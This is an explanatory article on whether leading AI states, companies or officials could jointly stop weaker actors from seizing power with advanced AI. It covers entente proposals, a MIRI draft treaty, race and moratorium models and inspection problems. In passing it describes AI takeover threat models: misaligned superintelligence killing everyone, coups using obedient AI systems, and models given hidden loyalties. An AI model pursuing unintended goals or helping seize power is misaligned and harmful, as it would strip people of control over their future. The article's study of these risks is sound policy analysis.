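# Could a coalition of the most capable actors stop others from seizing power with advanced technology?

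## The question and what it assumes

A coalition is a group of separate actors who coordinate to limit what others, and sometimes they themselves, may do. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see one as a safeguard. The few states, companies or officials with the most technological or coercive power at a given time (the "leaders") would join forces to stop anyone weaker from using advanced technology to take power. The idea is older than AI, and nuclear-armed rivals have acted on a version of it. Interest in it has revived because many researchers expect AI to shift power faster than any earlier technology.

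In a simple case, two states lead the world in AI. Their intelligence services learn that a third state, well behind both in money, chips and soldiers, is perhaps six months from a system that could disable other countries' defences and let it take control of those countries by force. The two leading states distrust each other. Together they could warn the third state off, cut its supplies or destroy its data centres. But each could also act alone, leave the job to the other, or hurry to finish such a system first. What each does depends a good deal on what it expects the other to do afterwards.

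The case is invented, though parts of it are already on the diplomatic agenda. In May 2026 Semafor reported that the United States planned to talk with China about keeping the most capable AI models away from non-state actors, among other topics. The two governments later discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

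### States, companies, and people within a state

Among states, the leaders are the United States and China. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* describes them as making the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind. Outsiders are actors who are less capable than the leaders and do not belong to their coalition. Here, that means every other state, plus any armed group or criminal network that gets hold of a model. The leaders would have to restrain them, which means using inducements, denial of supplies, threats or force to stop them from gaining or using a capability. An essay in the magazine Persuasion, which calls for a global ban on building superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field), lists export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence as the tools. No authority stands above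 the two leaders, so restraint would depend on their own strength and their willingness to keep it up.

The existing grouping consists of one leading power and its weaker partners, rather than two rivals working together against a third party. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, promised to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China is not a member, and VOA quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objecting to closed and exclusive groupings.

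Among companies, the leaders are the handful that train frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, and the outsiders are the firms that follow them, often by copying. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "distillation", which means training one's own model on the output of a stronger one. China called the charge groundless. A leading company has few ways to stop copying on its own. It can lobby, and it can withhold its models, as the American developer Anthropic did when it refused a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, but it cannot confiscate a competitor's chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. A coalition of companies therefore depends on governments, which may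 support or forbid it.

Within a single state, the leaders are the people whose cooperation a government needs, such as military commanders, intelligence services and senior officials. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call them a ruling coalition. Heads of state have always depended on such people, any of whom might turn on the person at the top. The outsider here is a faction, perhaps a group of officers or the executives of one AI company. The leaders have courts, police and a constitution on their side as long as people keep obeying them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could seize a state by replacing soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems, suggests that the powerful can keep each other in check if they agree on protections early, before anyone knows who will be in a position to grab power.

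We can learn little about one of these groups of actors from evidence about another. Governments once cooperated to keep a weapon from their neighbours, but we can't infer from this whether five chief executives or a general would honour a pact.

### Power and power seizure

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs adapt this to AI by defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Their definition covers wealth, weapons and control over what people believe, and it makes power a matter of degree.

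Power seizure is narrower and means taking control of one or more states without legitimate authority and against the resistance of others. An election winner who faces plenty of resistance hasn't seized power, because they have legitimate authority. A company that grows rich because people like its product has gained power without seizing it. The control doesn't have to last, so a junta that falls within a week has still seized power. Stead and Hobbs use "extreme" power concentration to describe a graver outcome, in which AI enables one actor or a small group to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A power seizure may lead to that outcome or stop well short of it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by a non-profit that advises people on careers, notes that there could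 be a long path from taking over one institution to making all the important decisions about the future.

The definition also leaves it unclear whether the coalition itself would be seizing power. Suppose the two leading states bomb the third state's data centres and then dictate what every other country may build. They now control many states against resistance. Whether they have seized power depends on whether anyone gave them the authority to do this, and it is hard to say who could give some states authority over others.

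### How a weaker actor could get ahead

An actor's strength has usually depended on how many people it could put to work. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs, and Amazon, which takes about 1.5 million people to run. Large states have more people and more money to pay them. If AI systems can do the work, a small group with enough chips and a good enough model no longer has to recruit those people or persuade them that the project is decent. The group may also not need to match its opponents' full strength. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

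A second mechanism is feedback. Once AI can do AI research, each better system speeds up work on the next. If a leader's systems double in capability every year, a follower one year behind has systems half as capable. But if the follower automates its research first and its systems begin to double every two months, it draws level in about ten weeks and is sixteen times as capable as the former leader after a year. The numbers are made up, but they show why people who take this possibility seriously care much more about who automates AI research first than about who is ahead now.

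But the same mechanism favours whoever is already ahead, since the leader will probably be the first to automate. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper on how the United States could reassure other countries about its intentions, uses compounding to explain how a small early American lead might grow into a much larger one. The effect could also be weak. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that runaway progress may not happen, or may fizzle out and let the laggards catch up.

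Theft is the more direct route for an outsider. A trained model is a file, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with training it. Stead and Hobbs observe that access to AI can shift instantly when someone hacks a system, gives it a hidden loyalty or takes control of it by force. Amodei mentions that states that develop no frontier AI but host foreign companies' large data centres could expropriate them. He adds that running a frontier model does not enable a government to advance the frontier. A thief therefore catches up with the owner, but to get ahead it must use the model in ways the owner will not, or strike before the owner notices.

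These writers worry that an actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), an actor with this advantage could make its dominance permanent by stopping all other AI programmes by force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that some writers think even a non-state actor could take over the world by reaching superintelligence first. The same paper allows that superintelligence might develop slowly and leave states time to adapt. In that event, the six months in the opening case would become years, and a surprise takeover by a weaker actor seems much less likely.

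### Four ideas about agreements

Free riding is benefiting from something without helping to provide it. Anthropic runs filters that block its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, and in some models the filters account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. The filters make everyone safer from a man-made epidemic, including competitors who save money by running none. Amodei worries that companies will drop such filters one after another for that reason. In the opening case, the free rider is whichever leader lets the other carry out the strike and face the retaliation.

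A commitment problem arises when nobody can rely on a promise because whoever made it will later gain by breaking it. For example, a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might promise to respect everyone's sovereignty. Others can still hurt it when it makes the promise, but not once it has the advantage. Foreign governments might fear that it would then undermine their survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling". Even a sincere promise does not help much, since a later government may not intend to keep it. The paper looks for ways to bind the state in advance, such as rules about sovereignty in the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave.

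Verification means checking that others are keeping an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that would cap how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system, and would ban dangerous research. Neither government would take the other's word, so each would need evidence of what the other's data centres are doing, and much of the proposal depends on how to get it. Verification exposes a breach but does not by itself make it less worthwhile. A state that expects to be beyond punishment by the time inspectors report may break the agreement anyway.

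An agreement is self-enforcing when no member, or group of members, gains by breaking it, as when drivers all keep to the same side of the road. Whether a ban on superintelligence could work this way depends on what its members believe. If a state values getting there first at 10, counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, and gets 0 if everyone refrains, its choice depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. At a chance of one in two, breaking the ban is worth 5 minus 50, a loss of 45, so the state will refrain even when nobody is watching. At one in fifty, breaking the ban is worth 9.8 minus 2, a gain of 7.8, so the state will defect, meaning break the agreement for its own gain. The choice changes at one in eleven, so two states with estimates on either side of that figure could sign the same ban when only one of them intends to keep it. These figures are only an illustration, but *Are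 we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches the same kind of result with a formal model of rival superpowers, in which a moratorium is in a state's own interest under certain conditions and the race continues under others.

A coalition against an outsider is also vulnerable because its purpose can run out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Its essay *The Coalition* (2025) compares such a halt to the Western powers' wartime alliance with the Soviet Union. The author grants that coalitions last only as long as the threat that produced them.

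### Where the danger comes from

Much of the literature sees the danger in the most capable actors, whereas the opening case assumes that it comes from less capable ones. Amodei ranks the actors he fears might seize power with AI: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, in that order. Forethought sees the biggest risks in heads of state, military officials and the people who run frontier AI projects. These are judgements, and Amodei's company competes with Chinese ones. But the reasoning is hard to fault, because an actor needs frontier AI to seize power with it, and the leaders are the ones who have it. Amodei fears that lone individuals and small groups could cause mass destruction, for instance with a pathogen. They need to be restrained too, but the ability to kill a million people does not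 necessarily give a group the ability to govern.

80,000 Hours observes that powerful people will fight hard to keep newcomers out, but also that most of those who could gain from extreme concentration of power are already very powerful. Both can be true, because a powerful person may want to stop every seizure except their own. At least one proposal relies on a coalition of weaker actors instead. On the forum LessWrong, eva b presents a draft agreement under which the middle powers, countries too weak to compete for superintelligence, would unite to stop anyone from building it, including the superpowers. The middle powers' alternative is to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty once it has won.

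Three positions have formed around the original question. One holds that the leaders can restrain the rest, because they control the money, the chips and the force, and all of them lose if an outsider wins. Another holds that their coalition would never form or would soon break up, because its members fear each other more than they fear anyone weaker. According to the last, the coalition would itself be the main danger, since actors who can stop everyone else can also rule everyone else. This last position needs the first to be at least half right: a coalition too weak to restrain anybody is too weak to dominate anybody. They part on these points:

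1. Whether the actor likeliest to seize power stands outside the coalition or belongs to it.
2. Whether rivals would recognise the same threat, and trust each other enough to act on it, before it was too late.
3. Whether the members would stay loyal once one of them, or a few together, could do better by turning on the rest.
4. Whether anyone can hold a determined outsider back, given that models leak and methods spread.
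5. Who could restrain the coalition after it had succeeded.

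## The case that the leaders can restrain the rest

People who hold this position argue that the leading states have the strongest reason to devote resources to preventing a newcomer from taking control of many states, because they have the most to lose. A small country that already lives under a great power's influence would mostly see one dominant power replaced by another, whereas the United States and China would lose their leading positions.

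The argument that the leaders have the most to lose is convincing if the danger is a takeover by people. Many writers on AI coalitions worry more about misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, in which case the leaders would lose no more than anyone else. They would still want to prevent it, but people tend to leave a danger that threatens everyone for others to deal with.

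The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested members of a large group free-ride because no single contribution makes much difference. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes the exceptions he allowed, which are groups that are quite small and groups in which coercion or some other device makes members act. In *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry on the theory, Olson adds that small groups can use selective incentives, which reward or punish individual members according to what they contribute.

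If stopping an outsider costs 60 and is worth 100 to each of two leaders, either would come out ahead by doing it alone. If the same total benefit were spread over a hundred small states, each would gain 2. Together they would still gain far more than they spent, but no single state would pay 60 to gain 2, and each could hope that the others would pay.

The same logic weakens the outsiders, who include almost all of the world's states and would have to organise a large group to break the leaders' hold. The economist Vilfredo Pareto saw this in trade policy, where one person who stands to gain a thousand francs will fight harder than a thousand people who each stand to lose one franc. The comparison slightly overstates the leaders' advantage, though, because exclusion from the world's most powerful technology is a much greater loss than one franc. A dozen middle-sized states might have enough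 at stake to organise against it.

Small groups have their own problem, in which the member with the most at stake ends up doing the others' share of the work. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small." If there is one dominant leader, the work still gets done. But if two leaders are nearly equal, and each would act alone if it had to, each may wait for the other to act.

Leaders also control chokepoints, which are necessary inputs with so few suppliers that anyone who controls them can limit everyone else. The chip industry has several, as Scher and colleagues point out. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed to print them. This leverage belongs mainly to the United States and its allies, and China is building its own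 supply chain. But a state far behind both has no other source of advanced chips. If cutting off supplies fails, the leaders can use their intelligence services to look for a data centre and their weapons to destroy it.

The leaders can also offer outsiders benefits in return for giving up the race. Suppose an outsider has one chance in twenty of reaching superintelligence first and values that outcome at 100. The chance is worth 5 to it, so it should accept chips, medicines and protection worth 10 instead. The leaders can provide these benefits because trained models are so cheap to copy. The outsider will refuse if it thinks its chances are better than one in ten, or if it doubts that the benefits will continue once it has nothing left to bargain with.

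### An entente of democracies

An offer of this kind is central to the "entente" that Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up its own systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to any country that supported its strategy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

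The entente would restrain autocracies and stop them from building AI that rivals the coalition's. Its members would share some of the profit from AI, but they would accept no limit on what they build, and the plan requires them to hurry. China is one of the two leaders, so the entente sets one leader and its partners against the other. It would have to turn China from a near-equal into an outsider before it could treat China as one. Amodei calls the strategy his current guess and expects it to be very difficult.

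The magazine Current Affairs finds this view of international relations simplistic because it sets good democracies against bad autocracies. The criticism has some force, since the plan relies on members staying democratic after they gain military superiority over everyone else. Amodei has since addressed part of this problem. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argued in 2026 that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, a limit on use that does not restrict how fast they develop it.

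The physicist Max Tegmark objects to the entente's speed. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) argues that the entente would start a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. Finishing means building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Tegmark thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the democracies scale up AI quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

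Amodei and Tegmark agree that people could lose control of such systems, but disagree about whether developers who hurry would keep control. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is much more likely than a loss of control may still prefer the entente. Tegmark answers that neither side should build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it, whichever outcome it fears more. That may be right, but it reassures a government only if its rival reasons the same way.

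Tegmark would have each country adopt safety standards for AI, like those for medicines and aircraft. Developers would have to show in numbers that they can control a system before they release it, and for the most dangerous kinds before they build it. His model is nuclear power, where regulators want the risk of a reactor meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year. Nobody can give such a guarantee for AGI, so it would be delayed while companies continued to sell AI tools that people can control. He expects the United States and China to adopt these standards out of self-interest. They would then have a reason to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world", so that companies could not avoid the standards by moving to countries with weak governments. Tegmark's plan therefore also has a coalition of leaders restraining outsiders, but its members would give up AGI themselves first.

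### The cautious contain the incautious

In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, calls companies and governments cautious if they take misalignment very seriously and incautious if they do not, regardless of how they are governed. He hopes that at any given time the cautious actors together have the power to "contain" the rest, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Cautious actors that race ahead may cause a catastrophe that endangers everyone, but if they stop, incautious actors will get ahead. The cautious therefore have to keep developing AI, partly because they may need powerful systems to contain the others.

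Karnofsky imagines containment developing in steps. Researchers work out tests for dangerous systems, and the leading companies promise not to build or deploy anything that fails. Newer companies make the same promise because employees and investors expect it. Governments later write this promise into regulations and treaties, and watch for projects that use huge amounts of computing power without disclosing their safety practices. They could respond with threats of sanctions, cyberattacks or even military force. Meanwhile, the cautious developers would guard their trained models against theft and use their own safe systems to find and fix security holes before anyone exploits them.

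Coalition members would give up speed and some profit. Two competitors might need to merge or agree to slow down together, which antitrust law could prevent. A company might also have to keep a profitable system off the market.

But someone has to decide which developers are cautious. Karnofsky concedes that a developer can easily persuade itself that its systems are safer than others' and that it should go ahead. Almost any leading company could qualify for such a coalition by calling itself cautious. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky also rejected the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, some of the leaders are racing because they want to, and there may be too few cautious developers to contain them.

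### A halt led by the United States and China

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that would stop everyone, including the states enforcing the ban, from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Their main concern is misalignment, though they think a halt would also help against misuse and concentrated power. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. So they start with the two leaders and aim to include every other country.

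An Executive Council would govern the coalition, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. The Council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto what the coalition's technical staff proposed. Other members could recommend amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power lies and lets the coalition revise its rules quickly.

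The training limits are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The table gives the limits for new models and how long a small and a very large cluster of Nvidia's H100 chips would take to reach them.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days | Up to 100 seconds |
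| 10^22 to 10^24 | US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing | 7.3 days to 2 years | 100 seconds to 2.8 hours |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | Over 2 years | Over 2.8 hours |

The upper limit of 10^24 operations is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much computation to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

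Someone with a large data centre could break the ban in an afternoon, so the coalition would also have to monitor chips. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. Inspectors there would use tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use to check what the chips were doing. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models.

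Limits on computation become less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations would achieve what takes 10^24 now. Members would therefore also ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, into training spread across many small sites, and into faster AI chips. The ban would extend to funding, publishing and teaching this research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

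To check this, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make the idea plausible. This would still be the hardest part of the plan to enforce. Chips are bulky and use a lot of electricity, whereas the authors concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

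The coalition could use access to AI chips to reward states that join and penalise those that stay out. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but by default they would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Even members would need the Council's consent to buy the equipment, since a state might otherwise join, build factories and leave. A non-member could still rent computing power in a member's monitored data centre, but the coalition could end that too.

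If export controls failed, members would move on to diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The next step would be what the draft calls Protective Actions: sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member could take these against another member or an outsider if it had credible evidence that the target was trying to build superintelligence. They would have to be proportionate and a last resort, and the attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions for stopping. It could not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review each action. A state could leave the coalition with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Members could still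 attack it if it later began work on superintelligence.

The two leaders would be harder to hold to these rules than anyone else. Surprise inspections need the Council's consent, so either the United States or China could block one on its own soil. To compensate, each would receive all the data the technical staff collect and run its own intelligence effort to check on the other. The agreement between them would therefore rest on mutual surveillance and the threat of force. The two governments could also rewrite the rules that everyone else has to follow.

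Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would have drawbacks for members: the United States would lose its lead, everyone would miss out on some useful AI, inspections could leak secrets, and investors would lose money. Governments would also gain powers they could abuse. But Scher and colleagues argue that without a halt, between one and ten people might control superintelligence.

They believe the agreement would have worked technically if governments had adopted it at once, but acknowledge that the political will was missing. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with a joint declaration and then secure communication channels. One of their technical assumptions is now out of date. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not capable enough to advance AI research much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. AI systems now do a growing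 share of the leading developers' research, so inspectors would also have to monitor what people use the models for, which the authors expected to be more intrusive and perhaps impossible.

### Binding outsiders and binding members

Suppose the two leaders in the opening case stop the third state but accept no limits themselves. The third state can no longer seize power, but a few months later one of the leaders may finish a system that can do everything they feared from the third state. If both leaders had also accepted limits, neither could finish such a system without cheating.

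The entente mostly constrains outsiders. Such a pact is easier to form because its members gain from it and don't need to trust each other much. The November 2026 agreement between the United States and its nine partners is a modest version of this kind of pact. But these pacts give excluded states a reason to hurry or to build in secret, because those states fear the members' lead. The promise to share benefits is also subject to the commitment problem.

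A pact that binds its own members gives outsiders a better reason to comply, because they would know that the states demanding restraint were not racing ahead. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, let the recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. But such a pact also makes cheating more tempting, because a secret project that might gain a few months in a race could win outright if everyone else had stopped. Scher and colleagues think that governments that understood the danger would see they had nothing to gain from cheating, but also say that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

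## The case that the leaders could not agree

People who doubt that a coalition would form usually grant that the United States and China could together hold back almost any third state, but they expect the two to be too busy competing with each other to do it. When a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a country that stopped alone would give China an enormous advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts that the institute pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

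The two leaders could in principle join forces against outsiders while still racing each other. To do so, they would have to share intelligence about AI programmes and agree on which ones were dangerous. Each would also have to trust the other not to help an outsider quietly or use the crisis to pull ahead. This would be hard when each government thinks the other may soon be able to dominate it.

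### When racing is the best choice

Suppose two leading states can each race or pause, where pausing means developing AI more slowly and with every precaution. Winning is worth 10 and coming second is worth 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, it wins. The chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and hurts both states equally is 10% if one races and 15% if both do. The table gives a state's average payoff for three levels of harm from a disaster. All the numbers are invented.

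| What the two states do | Disaster costs 10 | Disaster costs 60 | Disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 8 | 3 | −1 |
| It pauses, its rival races | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| Both race | 2.75 | −4.75 | −10.75 |

If a disaster means a loss of 10, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2.75 each, although they would get 5 each if both paused. If the loss is 60, each state does best by copying its rival, so a pact can last, but a state that expects the other to cheat will race. If the loss is 100, a state should pause even if its rival races.

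Only the harm from a disaster differs between the columns. Once that harm passes 40, a state should pause if its rival does, and once it passes 85, the state should pause regardless. But raising the harm gives both states a reason to pause only because the disaster hurts them both. A government that mainly fears living under its rival's rule will value winning more, so the harm would have to be even greater before it paused.

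### More competitors, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which teams choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a random level of capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. "Enmity" measures how much teams mind losing to each other, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

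When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level equal to the highest possible capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. If the result is above 1, each team takes every precaution. Lowering its safety level improves a team's chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous. With many teams in the race, each rarely wins, so it has less reason to care about that danger.

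The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and capability can range from 0 to 2.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team cuts safety to compensate when it knows it is weak, and a strong team also cuts safety when it knows a rival is close behind. Halving the enmity among five teams that know nothing about any team's capability reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but a larger field can be safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

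These results suggest that a coalition could reduce the danger in one way and increase it in another. Fewer competitors usually means less danger, so keeping outsiders out of the race could help even if the leaders went on racing. But monitoring would show each leader how close the other was, which could increase the danger. The model doesn't include agreements, so it leaves out the main benefit of monitoring, which is that states can catch cheats. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately, and that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust this requires.

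In their model, maximum enmity means that a competitor considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. But a government that thinks superintelligence might kill everyone, including its own citizens, would consider that disaster worse, however much it feared its rival.

### When a moratorium pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that stays in control of its AI is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W = 1, the winner takes everything. Each state loses C in a disaster, and C can be greater than 1, so a disaster can be worse than total defeat. A state that wins after pausing never causes a disaster, but one that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing one, based on surveys of AI researchers.

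The state with more computing power and better research is more likely to win the race to build superintelligence. How much more likely depends on σ, the uncertainty about what building it takes and whether anyone can. When σ is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory. Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), where e is about 2.718.

If q is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, it does at least as well by pausing under these conditions:

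- If its rival pauses: C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1
- If its rival races: C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

A mutual moratorium is self-enforcing when both states meet the first condition. A state that meets both conditions will pause whatever the other does. The table gives the smallest C that meets each condition when the states are equally matched (q = 1/2).

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | C needed if the rival pauses | C needed if the rival races |
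|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, two governments would race if they thought a disaster was only as bad as victory is good. If they thought it was three times as bad, they could keep a moratorium, provided each expected the other to keep it. With more doubt about whether anyone can win the race, pausing becomes attractive even if a disaster seems much less bad.

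Unequal rivals have a different problem, because the stronger one may want to pause when the weaker one does not. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. It should pause whatever its rival does once C reaches about 1.4, but its rival should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one tries to overtake it. This supports restraining outsiders, since an actor that is behind has more reason to take the risk. It also means that a cautious leader may pause without anyone following its example.

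So the doubters are wrong if they mean that self-interest always forces states to race. Whether it does now depends on what governments believe about C, and the evidence about those beliefs is weaker. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites opinion polls, researchers' warnings, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But researchers and poll respondents don't decide whether a state races, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

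A pause in the model is also easier to accept than a real ban would be, because a state that pauses is still developing AI. In the first row of the table, it has an 18% chance of winning even against a rival that races. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, nobody could win for decades. The model includes only two states, and the modelers expect that adding more would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

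### Inspections that reveal too much

A state whose best choice is to copy its rival needs to know what the rival is doing. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why states so rarely limit their weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) finds this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. In the paper's formal model, if inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, some level of inspection would make a deal possible however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect inspection, the other side would notice a breach at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. It would lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

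But inspectors may also find out where a base is vulnerable or how few weapons it holds, and the inspecting state may then prefer to attack or build up its own forces. A workable deal therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it invites an attack. If inspectors need to see 70% of a country's sites to be confident it is complying, and the country becomes vulnerable once they have seen 50%, no deal will satisfy both sides.

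Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the saddest of their cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

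Rivals have sometimes found a way around the problem. In the 1980s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that their own side couldn't accept them. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it, and the two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

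AI data centres may be harder to inspect safely. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement for the United States and China to declare and monitor all large training runs. Data centres are easy to find, but the same chips may serve companies, spies and the armed forces. A monitor who checks how the chips are used could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Better analytical tools make cheating easier to detect, but they also reveal more secrets from the same data. The inspected state then releases less data, so its rival grows more suspicious and asks for more access, which makes the worry about spying worse.

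Daley suggests designing monitoring systems to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state is complying, but calls it conjecture whether this would work against a hostile government. The proposal also assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that did expect this would have no reason to warn its rival of what it was building.

A pact that restrains only outsiders largely avoids this problem for its members, since they can inspect a third country without opening their own data centres. But the third country would have the same reason to refuse inspection that Iraq had.

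### Holding out for better terms

Even governments that trusted the inspections would have to agree on what to limit and at what level. A freeze at present levels, for example, would preserve the American lead. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models states as first bargaining over which agreement to adopt, then having to enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

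Political scientists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats loses years of benefits when the other side retaliates. Fearon agrees that this expectation helps enforce an agreement but finds that it can also make one harder to negotiate. The longer an agreement will last, the more its terms are worth, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones.

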